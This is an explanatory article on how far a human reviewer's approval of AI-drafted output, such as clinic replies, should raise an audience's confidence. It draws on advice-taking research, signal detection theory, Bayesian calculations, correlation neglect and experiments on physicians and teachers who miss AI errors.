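# When a human sign-off on AI output deserves trust

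## What a human sign-off is and how people use advice

A human sign-off is a person's recorded or announced approval of an AI output, which other people then see or rely on. Doctors approve model-drafted medical advice, lawyers sign briefs, and paid raters accept or reject answers that AI developers then use in training. The reviewer is the person who examines the output and gives or withholds approval. The audience is whoever acts on the approved output. This is often a member of the public, but it can also be an overseer, meaning a manager, auditor, regulator or AI developer who supervises a system by relying on reviewers' approvals.

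Suppose a patient writes to her clinic to ask whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back while she is on blood pressure tablets. A language model drafts a reply saying she can, for a few days. A doctor with forty drafts to clear before lunch reads it and clicks "approve", and the patient receives it with his name at the bottom. She takes the ibuprofen. The doctor missed that her record shows poor kidney function, which makes the combination risky. At the end of the month, the clinic's manager sees that doctors approved 97% of the drafts and concludes that the model works well.

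The doctor let an error through. The patient and the manager then treated his approval as proof of a careful check, although neither knew how often he misses errors. So we need to ask both whether a reviewer catches errors and whether the audience knows how well he does. A reviewer who catches only half of a model's errors can still be useful to people who know that figure. If they assume he catches nearly all of them, the sign-off creates unwarranted trust, meaning more confidence than the review supports.

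### Trust and reliance

*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) follows John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 work on automation in distinguishing trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. People's trust in advice does not always match their reliance on it. In the experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much to donate, some of them after a conversation with a language model or a human advisor. They preferred the model's advice, but donations did not differ between the model, the human and no advice. Only 64% of the people with a human advisor believed they were talking to a human, but the donation result was the same among those who did. A clinic therefore learns little about what patients will do by asking whether they trust approved answers.

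Reliance can go right or wrong in two ways each:

| | Audience follows it | Audience rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Right output | Calibrated: a correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| Wrong output | Over-reliance | Calibrated: a correct rejection |

Calibrated reliance means relying on outputs as much as their actual accuracy warrants. It is harder to measure than the table suggests, because a person who accepts an answer may already have held the same view. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) raises this objection to experiments that record only whether people accept or reject an output. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), ten scored reliance roughly as in the table, and ten counted only the cases in which the person's first answer conflicted with the AI's. Prior agreement also matters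 for reviewers, because people who agree with an AI's conclusion may scrutinise its reasoning less, according to research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026).

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build the conflict into their definition. Their reliance level is the probability that a person goes with the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the person's own:

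γ = Pr(final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ own recommendation)

Over-reliance then means a higher γ than an ideally rational person would have with the same information, and under-reliance means a lower one. They also distinguish the loss caused by following the AI too often or too seldom from the loss caused by following it on the wrong occasions, which they call discrimination loss.

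Suppose a patient disagrees with the approved answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, and 80 of those answers are right. If she follows 80 answers at random and rejects the rest, she will be right about 68 times (64 from following and 4 from rejecting). If she could pick out exactly the 80 good answers, she would be right every time with the same level of reliance. If nothing she can see distinguishes good answers from bad, her best policy is to follow all 100 and be right 80 times. That policy would count as 20 cases of over-reliance in the table, but as none under Guo and colleagues' definition, because nobody with her information could do better.

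Most people who see a sign-off are close to that last position. The patient can't check the pharmacology, so how far she should follow the reply depends on how good the model is and how many of its errors the doctor stops.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Following an approved output is a kind of advice-taking, which psychologists were studying long before chatbots. Their standard method is the judge-advisor experiment, usually traced to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. A participant, the "judge", makes a first estimate, receives advice, and then gives a final estimate. Researchers summarise the result as the weight on advice:

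weight on advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If the first estimate is 40, the advice is 60 and the final estimate is 50, the weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of historical events and paid a bonus for accuracy. In his sample question, about the opening of the Suez Canal, the first estimate is 1905 and the advice is 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so both figures are off by more than 35 years, but their midpoint is off by less than two. Averaging is a good default when judge and advisor are about equally competent because their errors partly cancel.

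The students gave the advice a mean weight of 0.27 rather than averaging it equally with their own estimates. The weights that would have served them best averaged 0.44. Even so, the advice cut their mean error from 56.2 years to 44.8, and Yaniv calculated that raising every weight by 0.17 would have gained them only a few per cent more, so most of the benefit came from considering a second opinion at all. Other experiments found similar weights. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) puts the usual shift at 30–35% of the distance from a person's own estimate to the advice. These averages hide a good deal of variation because, as *Seeking advice* notes, people combine their own estimate with the advice only some of the time.

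Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. Yaniv argues that people do it because they know the reasons behind their own opinion but not those behind the advisor's. His results are consistent with this. Students who knew more gave advice less weight (0.20, against 0.33 for those who knew less), and in a later experiment the more knowledgeable students gave advice less weight the further it was from their own estimate.

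The measure records how far someone moved, and a large move is good only if the advice was good, so taking more advice is not always better. In the example above, a weight of 1 is perfect if the true answer is 60 and the worst possible choice between the two figures if it is 40. In Yaniv's third experiment, a computer generated advice, half of which pointed towards the truth and half away from it. The more knowledgeable students gave the helpful advice weights of 0.27 to 0.33 and the unhelpful advice 0.18 to 0.29, depending on its distance from their own estimate. They could tell the two apart only slightly, and across all participants the advice barely improved accuracy.

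People respond to signs of an advisor's quality. In *Taking advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) trained participants to different levels and found that all judges took more advice from advisors with more experience than themselves. Even experienced judges took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help completely. On the most important judgments, experienced judges took about twice as much advice, which Harvey and Fischer interpreted as a way of sharing responsibility. A manager who acts on an approved output may also want to share responsibility, a motive unrelated to whether the output is right.

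Reputation can correct a mistaken view of an advisor, but only if people see how the advice turns out. Collins, Percy and colleagues (2011) found in *Integrating Advice and Experience* that people who rely on advice alone learn which sources are reliable much as they learn any other predictive cue. But Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) concluded in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* that an advisor may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. The patient in the example may never find out whether the ibuprofen harmed her kidneys, so she has little to learn from.

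These results may not fully apply to sign-offs, because discounting advice requires a first opinion to defend. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. The doctor, however, reads the draft first, and the patient may have no opinion of her own. Both may therefore rely more on what they read than the students did.

### Do people prefer advice from humans or from algorithms?

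If people distrust machines, a human name on a machine's output should make them more willing to use it, but the evidence that people distrust machines is mixed. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people became less willing to use a statistical algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

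Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the same studies who had not seen the algorithm perform chose it more often than a human's judgment. The results therefore do not show a general dislike of algorithms, though many later writers read them that way. In Logg and colleagues' own experiments, people relied more on advice when they were told it came from an algorithm. In one, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the truth. The mean weight on advice was 0.45 when the advice was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to other people. Experienced professional forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

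In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021), 1,500 people counted the people in photographs of crowds. Participants gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the average guess of 5,000 people, and the gap was wider for harder pictures. When the advice was double the true number, they reduced the weight they gave the algorithm by over 14 points and the weight they gave the average guess by 11.

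Much of the disagreement depends on what people think machines are good at. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, gave participants identical advice beside a small icon of either a person or a computer. Most participants expected an AI to do better than the average person at dating paintings, recognising cities and guessing incomes, and on those tasks they acted on the computer's advice more often. For spotting sarcasm, 80% expected the person to do better, and participants acted on the person's advice more often. Among those who changed their answers, the source made little difference to how they used the advice.

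Two large meta-analyses found some aversion to AI. Both report effects as Cohen's d, the difference between groups in standard deviations. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pooled 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People preferred AI (d = 0.27) where they saw it as more capable than humans and saw no need for personalisation, as in predicting a product's sales (MIT Sloan's example). Otherwise they preferred humans (d = −0.50). *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) found that consumers were averse to AI on average (d = −0.21), but that this aversion had shrunk to almost nothing in the most recent studies.

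A sign-off should therefore increase acceptance most in fields such as medicine, where people want someone to consider their particular case, and perhaps very little for a sales forecast. A sign-off also fits people's preference for having a human put the information together, which *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up to the 2015 study, reports from earlier research.

### Why a name on an output persuades

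Three older theories explain how a reviewer's name could change what an audience does. The first is source credibility, the expertise and honesty that an audience attributes to a message's source. In the classic test, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. They attributed one article, on whether an atomic submarine was feasible yet, to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Students learned the facts equally well from either source, but far more of them moved towards the article's position when they thought the source was credible. This difference had disappeared a month later.

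Later research on advice fits this. In its survey of that research, *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) notes that people weigh advice by how expert and confident the advisor seems, which can lead them to give it too much or too little weight. These findings predict that a doctor's sign-off will persuade people more than a clerk's, and that it will be just as persuasive after a five-second glance as after a ten-minute check if people can't see which took place.

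Richard Petty and John Cacioppo argued in the 1980s that people weigh a message's content when they are motivated and able to think about it. Otherwise, people go by peripheral cues, which are features that persuade without bearing on whether the content is right. In an experiment Petty and Cacioppo published with Rachel Goldman in 1981, students heard arguments for a new compulsory final exam. Students went mainly by the strength of the arguments if the exam would start soon enough to affect them, but if it was ten years away, they went mainly by whether the proposal came from an expert commission or a high-school class. Trust may have a similar effect. According to *Trust is a two-way street* (2025), people who trust an advisor are more likely to follow the advice without scrutinizing it.

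A pharmacist would probably read the ibuprofen reply for its content, while a tired patient would look for the doctor's name. That is reasonable of her, because the name is good evidence about the reply if the doctor really checks it. But she can't tell whether he does, and if he doesn't, his name is only a peripheral cue.

Trust transfer occurs when trust in a familiar person or body extends to something associated with it. Peter Strub and T. B. Priest described an early case in a 1976 study of marijuana users, who accepted strangers on the word of people they already trusted. *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web* (2003), by Katherine Stewart, examined how a link from a trusted site can lend trust to an unfamiliar one when visitors see the two as related. By the same process, a human sign-off should create trust that outlasts the approved message. A patient who has received twenty AI-drafted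 replies under her doctor's name may come to trust the model itself, even when she uses it at home and no doctor reads its answers.

Like the audience, the reviewer takes advice, in his case from the model. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. A reviewer with this bias approves the model's errors along with its right answers. If the audience then counts his approval as a second, independent opinion, it commits correlation neglect, the mistake of treating sources that share errors as if they were independent.

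## How far a sign-off should raise confidence

The doctor in the clinic has a detection task, like a radiologist looking for tumours. Most drafts are fine, but a few contain an error, and he has to tell them apart on imperfect evidence. Psychologists analyse such tasks with signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose applying to people who oversee AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, which is how readily he reports an error given the evidence he has noticed. A doctor may approve the ibuprofen reply because he doesn't know that the combination is risky for weak kidneys, which is a problem of sensitivity. He may also half-suspect an error but decide that it isn't worth holding up the queue, which is response bias. A course in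 pharmacology would improve his sensitivity but do little to change his response bias.

Both quantities can be worked out from two rates. The correct-approval rate is the share of right outputs that a reviewer approves, and the false-approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that he approves. Suppose the clinic's model drafts 1,000 replies and gets 900 of them right. A lax reviewer approves 98% of the right drafts and 80% of the wrong ones. A strict reviewer approves 95% of the right drafts and 20% of the wrong ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which treats checking AI work as a detection task, gives the standard formula for sensitivity:

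d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of right outputs rejected)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reviewer who rejects right and wrong drafts equally often has a d′ of 0. The lax reviewer has a d′ of about 1.2 and the strict one about 2.5, so the strict reviewer is better at spotting errors as well as more willing to reject drafts. If the lax reviewer rejected more drafts until he stopped 80% of the wrong ones, he would also send back about 320 of the 900 right ones, compared with 45 for the strict reviewer.

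How willing to reject should a reviewer be? The best threshold depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs:

threshold = (share right / share wrong) × (cost of a needless rejection / cost of a missed error)

The reviewer should reject a draft when what he sees is sufficiently more likely in a wrong draft than in a right one. The threshold for that ratio is the odds that the model is right, multiplied by the harm of a needless rejection and divided by the harm of a missed error. Each harm includes the lost benefit of the correct decision. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 9 for a model that is right 90% of the time and 99 for one that is right 99% of the time. A reviewer with fixed sensitivity who follows this rule will let through a larger share of errors as they become rarer. If the evidence is normally distributed, as the theory usually assumes,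 the lax reviewer's rates would be optimal only if a missed error were about 1.6 times as bad as a needless rejection, and the strict reviewer's only if it were about 3.3 times as bad. Both ratios look low for a clinic, because a missed error in drug advice is usually far worse than a needless rewrite.

An AI's recommendation can shift a person's threshold for saying yes without changing how often they are right. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was present, while those who had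 only the tools needed about as much as people working alone. Knowing more about the task improved sensitivity but had no effect on the threshold.

The participants were lay people solving word puzzles, and the threshold was for saying yes to a theme, not for approving the AI's answer. The result still shows a risk in monitoring reviewers by accuracy alone, because the mix of errors can change while accuracy stays the same.

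### From an approval to a probability

The patient sees only the drafts that the doctor approved, so what she needs is the chance that a draft is right given his approval. Bayes' rule supplies it:

P(right | approved) = m·c / [m·c + (1 − m)·f]

In this formula, m is the share of the model's outputs that are right, c is the correct-approval rate and f is the false-approval rate. The numerator counts the right drafts that are approved, and the denominator counts all approved drafts. The lax reviewer approves 882 right drafts and 80 wrong ones, so 91.7% of the 962 approved drafts are right. The strict reviewer approves 855 right drafts and 20 wrong ones, so 97.7% of the approved drafts are right.

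The patient knows none of these rates. Suppose she assumes that the doctor works out each answer himself, gets it right 90% of the time regardless of what the model wrote, and approves the draft if it matches his answer. On yes-or-no questions, such a doctor would approve 90% of the right drafts and 10% of the wrong ones, and 98.8% of the drafts he approved would be right.

| | Lax reviewer | Strict reviewer | Imagined independent judge |
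|---|---|---|---|
| Right drafts approved (of 900) | 882 | 855 | 810 |
| Wrong drafts approved (of 100) | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| Share of all drafts approved | 96.2% | 87.5% | 82.0% |
| Approved drafts that are right | 91.7% | 97.7% | 98.8% |
| Approved drafts that are wrong | 8.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |

She expects about 12 wrong replies in every 1,000 that carry a doctor's name. She gets 23 with the strict reviewer and 83 with the lax one, nearly seven times what she expects. The lax reviewer's shortfall is easy to miss in percentages, because the 98.8% of right answers she expects and the 91.7% she gets both sound high. Seeing the name raised her confidence by 8.8 points, from 90% to 98.8%. The strict reviewer's work justifies 7.7 of those points and the lax reviewer's only 1.7, so most of the confidence she gains from the lax reviewer's sign-off is unwarranted.

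The same calculation is simpler in odds. Before review, the odds that a draft is right are 9 to 1. An approval multiplies them by c/f, which is about 1.2 for the lax reviewer, 4.75 for the strict one and 9 for the imagined judge. The same ratio applies to a model of any accuracy, as long as the reviewer's two rates stay the same. If a model is right only 60% of the time, the lax reviewer's approval raises the chance of a right answer to 65%, and the strict reviewer's raises it to 88%. If a reviewer approves wrong drafts as often as right ones, his ratio is 1 and his approval is no evidence that a draft is right, however well qualified he is.

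### Why an approval rate is uninformative

The clinic's manager had a different number, the share of drafts that doctors approved. The lax reviewer approves about 96% of the model's drafts. A perfect reviewer would also approve 96% if the model were 96% accurate. One in twelve of the lax reviewer's approved drafts is wrong and none of the perfect reviewer's are, but the manager can't tell from the approval rate which reviewer she has. She also couldn't spot a doctor who rejected 4% of drafts at random without reading any.

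Comparing approval rates over time can mislead her further. If the strict reviewer replaced the lax one, the approval rate would fall from 96% to 87.5%. She might conclude that the model had got worse, or that the new doctor was being difficult, even though the error rate among approved replies had dropped by almost three-quarters.

If the doctor and the model were each right 90% of the time and erred independently, he would approve only 82% of the drafts. An approval rate of 97% means that either both are much more accurate than that or the doctor is going along with the model's errors. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) makes a similar point about panels of AI systems. Fewer disagreements than independence predicts can be evidence that the advisers depend on each other, but only after accounting for easy questions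 and differences in accuracy.

To decide between these explanations, the manager would need to see what doctors do with drafts she already knows are wrong, because more months of approvals won't help.

### When the reviewer and the model share errors

The lax reviewer approves 882 of the right drafts and rejects 20 of the wrong ones, so he judges 902 of the 1,000 correctly. A patient who believes he is about 90% accurate is correct, but she wrongly assumes that his errors are independent of the model's. She expects him to misjudge 10 of the 100 wrong drafts, and he misjudges 80. His overall accuracy is still about 90% because he approves most drafts and most drafts are right. A doctor who approved every draft unread would also be correct 900 times in 1,000.

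The 98.8% is a case of a general formula. If K independent advisers are each right with probability p on a yes-or-no question, and they all agree, Sasahara and colleagues show that they are right with probability

1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^K]

If each adviser is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is 98.8% likely to be right with two advisers and 99.9% with three. Adding a pharmacist's sign-off to the doctor's should raise confidence by less than this if the advisers make similar errors, because they will then be unanimously wrong more often than the formula allows. The model and the doctor would both be wrong on about 10 drafts in 1,000 if their errors were independent, compared with 80 with the lax reviewer.

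The doctor and the AI could make the same error for several reasons. Both may have worked without the patient's kidney results, or both may have learned from the same out-of-date guideline. Automation bias, the doctor's tendency to defer to the AI, also leads to shared errors.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. The chance that a patient has the disease is 6.5% after one flag and 83.1% after two independent flags. If the doctor flagged the patient only because the AI did, the chance is still 6.5%, and a patient who reads the two flags as independent could have treatment she very probably doesn't need.

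Amin and colleagues go on to model someone who makes this mistake. A person wants to estimate an unknown quantity. The world contains a large pool of independent and equally noisy clues about it. The person averages the clues she has, and the AI averages its own. The overlap parameter, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has, so at λ = 0 everything the AI contributes is new and at λ = 1 none of it is. A perfectly rational person would allow for the overlap, and the AI could never make her estimates worse on average. The person in the model knows exactly how accurate she and the AI each are, but her correlation neglect leads her to count the shared clues twice. Her expected squared error is

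1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

Each τ is a precision, which is higher when information is less noisy. τ₀ is the precision of what she knew at the outset, τ_H that of her own clues, and τ_A that of the AI's clues. The first term is the error she would have if the sources were independent, and the second is the error added by their overlap.

If she ignored the AI, her error would be 1/(τ₀ + τ_H). Comparing the two expressions shows that the AI always helps her when λ is below one half, because most of what it contributes is new. When λ is above one half, the AI makes her worse off unless its precision exceeds (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τ_H). Suppose that τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and that she already has 70% of the AI's clues. The AI then harms her estimates if it is less than 0.8 times as precise as her own clues. Once it is about 1.06 times as precise, she would do better to adopt its answer. Combining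 her judgment with the AI's answer beats using either alone only between those two figures, and at an overlap of 75% or more it never does.

The argument also applies to a patient who counts a model's reply and a doctor's approval as separate evidence. It suggests that a reviewer should look at information the AI didn't have. In the paper's model, a better AI that draws more clues from the same pool overlaps with the person about as much as before, so upgrading the clinic's AI wouldn't by itself make the doctor's view more independent of it. Opening the kidney results would, if the AI never had them. The assumptions are generous, though, because real patients don't know how accurate their doctors are, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in fields such as medicine to later work.

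### Do people count dependent sources twice?

Many people double-count shared information when they combine reports, according to *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019). Participants estimated a number from the noisy signals of four computers. One group saw all four signals. Another group saw the first computer's signal and three reports, each averaging that signal with one of the others. Both groups had enough information to reach the same best estimate, but anyone in the second group who simply averaged the four numbers would give the first signal a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%.

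In one task from a variant of the experiment, one group saw the plain signals 810, −822, −99 and 409, which average 74.5. A second group saw overlapping reports of 810, −6, 355.5 and 609.5, which average 442. The median estimate was 75 in the first group and 208.5 in the second.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant from 0, for someone who fully corrected for the overlap, to 1, for someone who ignored it. In the main experiment the median was 0.68 with overlapping reports and 0.05 with independent signals. Tripling the stakes barely lowered the median for overlapping reports (to 0.65), and people did not improve over ten rounds. Participants fell into two groups that the medians don't show. Some corrected almost perfectly, but many more ignored most or all of the overlap.

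The median fell to zero in a simpler version of the task, so people can make the correction when the problem is easy enough to see. Someone who receives an approved reply has a harder task than any of these participants, who were told where each number came from.

People make the same mistake with verbal evidence. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil found that people were as confident in a conclusion when several reports relied on one primary source as when each report had its own. This held even for people who had just said independent sources would be more convincing.

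### Second opinions

The results of three experiments in *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) don't fit neatly with the idea that people treat agreement as corroboration and so follow an AI more when a second opinion matches its answer. Participants judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with help from an AI that judged 15 of them correctly. In the first experiment (428 people), some participants also saw the verdict of another worker, who had judged the reviews without seeing the AI's answers. Lu and colleagues chose these workers so that they agreed with the AI on about 77%, 51% or 30% of the reviews.

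Second opinions made people follow the AI less often. This reduced over-reliance, most of all when peers often disagreed with the AI, but it also increased under-reliance, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. When a second opinion disagreed with the AI on a particular review, people were less likely to follow the AI, whether or not it was right. People who saw a second opinion that agreed with the AI were no more likely to follow it than people who saw no second opinion, and were somewhat less likely to follow it when it was wrong.

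The second experiment (516 people) tested whether it matters who gives the second opinion. Participants saw the same verdicts, but the researchers told some that these came from another person and others that they came from a second AI. The stated source had no significant overall effect on reliance. Two of the four groups with second opinions were less accurate than people who had none.

In the third experiment (336 people), participants saw a second opinion only if they asked for one. Over-reliance still fell and under-reliance still rose among everyone who had the option. Those who did ask showed signs of less over-reliance with no increase in under-reliance, but only when the peers usually agreed with the AI.

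So agreement didn't inflate reliance here, and a human source had no extra influence. This may not hold for sign-offs. The participants could read each review and, unlike the patient, judge it themselves. They also saw their peers disagree with the AI, on about a quarter of the reviews even in the high-agreement group, and these disagreements did the most to make them cautious. People who are shown a sign-off don't see such disagreements. The clinic's patients receive the drafts that the doctor approved and never learn whether he rejects any, or how many.

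Patients seem to treat agreement between a chatbot and a physician as corroboration. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 adults in China who had asked a chatbot about symptoms, then surveyed 546 people who had both done so and seen a health professional within six months. Interviewees often took a match as independent confirmation. One, who had feared that a stomach ache came from a virus in the news, trusted the doctor more after the chatbot and the doctor both attributed it to recent meals. In the survey, people who reported more matches also reported more trust in physicians, after allowing for how good they thought the AI was and how well it had helped them understand the diagnosis. The association was modest, at 0.15 points of trust for each point of agreement on five-point scales.

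A single survey of people's recollections can't show that the agreement caused the trust, and Ding and Wang did not adjust for other differences between respondents. These patients had also consulted the chatbot themselves, whereas a sign-off puts the doctor's name on text the AI wrote.

The interviewees' physicians were probably more independent of the AI than a doctor who reviews its drafts, since many patients didn't mention using a chatbot. But a chatbot's advice could still influence the physician through the patient. One interviewee with inflamed gums had learned from a chatbot that irrigation might be an alternative to extraction. When the dentist recommended extraction, the patient asked about irrigation, and the dentist agreed to try it. That agreement was real evidence in favor of irrigation, because a dentist can refuse a bad idea. But it was weaker evidence than if the dentist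 had proposed irrigation unprompted, and a patient who counted it as a second, independent recommendation would be giving the chatbot's suggestion too much weight.

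## Physicians checking an AI that grows less reliable

Measuring a reviewer's false-approval rate requires outputs already known to be wrong. For *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI, whose recommendations the researchers had edited so that some were wrong. The AI was right about 9 of the first 10 sounds, 6 of the next 10, 5 of the 10 after that and none of the last 10. For the last 10, the researchers also showed each sound beside the visual trace of a different recording, as a further clue that the system had broken down.

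Of the 48 participants, 11 were experienced doctors, 19 were residents, and 18 were final-year medical students, who were not yet physicians. The researchers told all of them that the AI had scored 96% in validation tests. Participants could replay each sound as often as they liked.

The physicians' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first of four blocks to 58% in the last. In the first block, they were less accurate than the AI would have been alone. In the other three, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than physicians working without it, whose accuracy hardly changed from block to block.

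The AI was wrong about all of the last ten sounds, and each sound had only two possible answers, so every mistake the physicians made in that block was an approval of a wrong output. Their false-approval rate was therefore about 42%, between the 20% of the clinic's strict reviewer and the 80% of its lax one.

Few participants noticed the AI getting worse. Afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned it unprompted, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly whether the AI had changed. On a five-point scale, average trust in it fell only from 3.4 in the first block to 3.0 in the last.

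Their decisions changed far more than their opinions did. The accuracy figures imply that they disagreed with the AI on between 9% and 29% of the sounds in the first block, and on 58% in the last. A hospital that counted disagreements could have spotted a failure that most of its doctors had missed. The clinic's manager can't judge a doctor by his approval rate, but if the same doctors suddenly approve far fewer drafts on similar cases, she has good reason to check the model. Schlicker and colleagues also think hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to detect malfunctions at scale.

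It is hard to know how well the 42% would hold on a ward. Participants had no patient in front of them and almost no clinical history. The blocks came in the same order for everyone, so fatigue or practice may have affected the results, and the researchers can't separate the effect of the mismatched traces from that of the AI's errors. Real malfunctions may also be subtler than a drop to zero within 40 cases, and doctors on a ward have less time to look for them.

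### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing techniques make people think about a case before they accept a machine's answer. A common version requires reviewers to record their own judgment first. Yaniv's students readily discounted advice once they had made their own estimates, which is good reason to expect this to work.

Schlicker and colleagues had half of the participants classify each sound, look at the AI's answer and then decide whether to change their own. The other half saw the AI's answer first. Judging first did not help. In the last block, where the AI was wrong about every sound, participants who judged first got 52% of their final answers right, against 65% for the others, so they approved 48% of the wrong outputs instead of 35%. With 24 people in each group, and no overall difference between the groups across the experiment, it would be rash to conclude that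 cognitive forcing does harm, but whenever someone switched to the AI's answer in that block, they gave up a correct one.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively attribute this to self-doubt. As the AI got worse, participants' own first answers stayed as accurate as before, but they lost confidence in those answers faster than they lost trust in the AI. They may have taken each disagreement with the AI as a sign of their own mistakes.

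The technique has done better in other studies. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with showing people the AI's explanations, although people gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes two experiments modelled on RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prison inmates in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its assessment and click one button to confirm it or another to modify it. They agree with it 96.8% of the time. In the experiments, wrong recommendations lowered accuracy more when participants saw them before making a judgment than after.

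These results can be reconciled if judging first protects a reviewer from anchoring, the pull of the first answer he sees, but not from believing that the AI is a better judge than he is. The physicians had a 96% accuracy figure that looked published to weigh against what they heard themselves. Deferring to the AI is sensible for anyone less accurate than that as long as the figure still holds, so the physicians needed some reason to suspect that it no longer did.

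### How labels and explanations affect corrections

Reviewers miss some errors even when they have all the information they need to find them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was harsh. Others saw one with a single correct answer, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was lenient. The researchers attributed the 5 to either a colleague or an AI, then asked the teachers to grade the exercise themselves.

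When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points away from the fair grade on average. The AI label widened that gap by 0.3 of a point, or 22%. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

The label had a real effect, but it was small compared with the error that remained under either label. The teachers started with a grade that was three points off and a checklist that showed the correct one, yet their final grades were still off by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average. That is a poor result for about the easiest check one could design, although some of the gap may be deliberate, because several teachers commented that they consider illness or a difficult home life when grading.

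To explain why a harsh AI gets more deference than a lenient one, Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, told Monash Business School that "when it's being strict, people read that as competence". The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the effect itself. Teachers rated the AI as less able than a human grader whether it was harsh or lenient, though by a smaller margin when it was harsh, and they gave these ratings after grading. The AI label had a clear effect on younger, more highly educated and more technologically confident teachers, but no clear effect on the rest. The differences between these groups are uncertain, but they don't support choosing reviewers for their enthusiasm for technology.

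A natural remedy is to have the AI give its reasons. Jacqueline Lane of Harvard Business School, Boussioux and colleagues tested this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025). In their experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 early-stage innovations should advance in a competition, working either alone, with an AI's recommendation, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. Evaluators with AI made better decisions than those working alone and were 19% more likely to side with the AI's recommendations, especially its rejections. The rationales increased compliance but didn't improve decisions beyond what the recommendation alone achieved.

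Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a later summary of the experiment, is less favourable to explanations. It reports roughly 75% agreement with the AI in both AI groups, compared with 54% among people working alone, and reports that adding a rationale cancelled the improvement from the recommendation alone. Evaluators who read a persuasive case for rejection turned down more proposals that a panel of four experts thought worth advancing. The two accounts differ on whether explanations left evaluators better off than having no AI, but neither finds that explanations improved on the recommendation alone.

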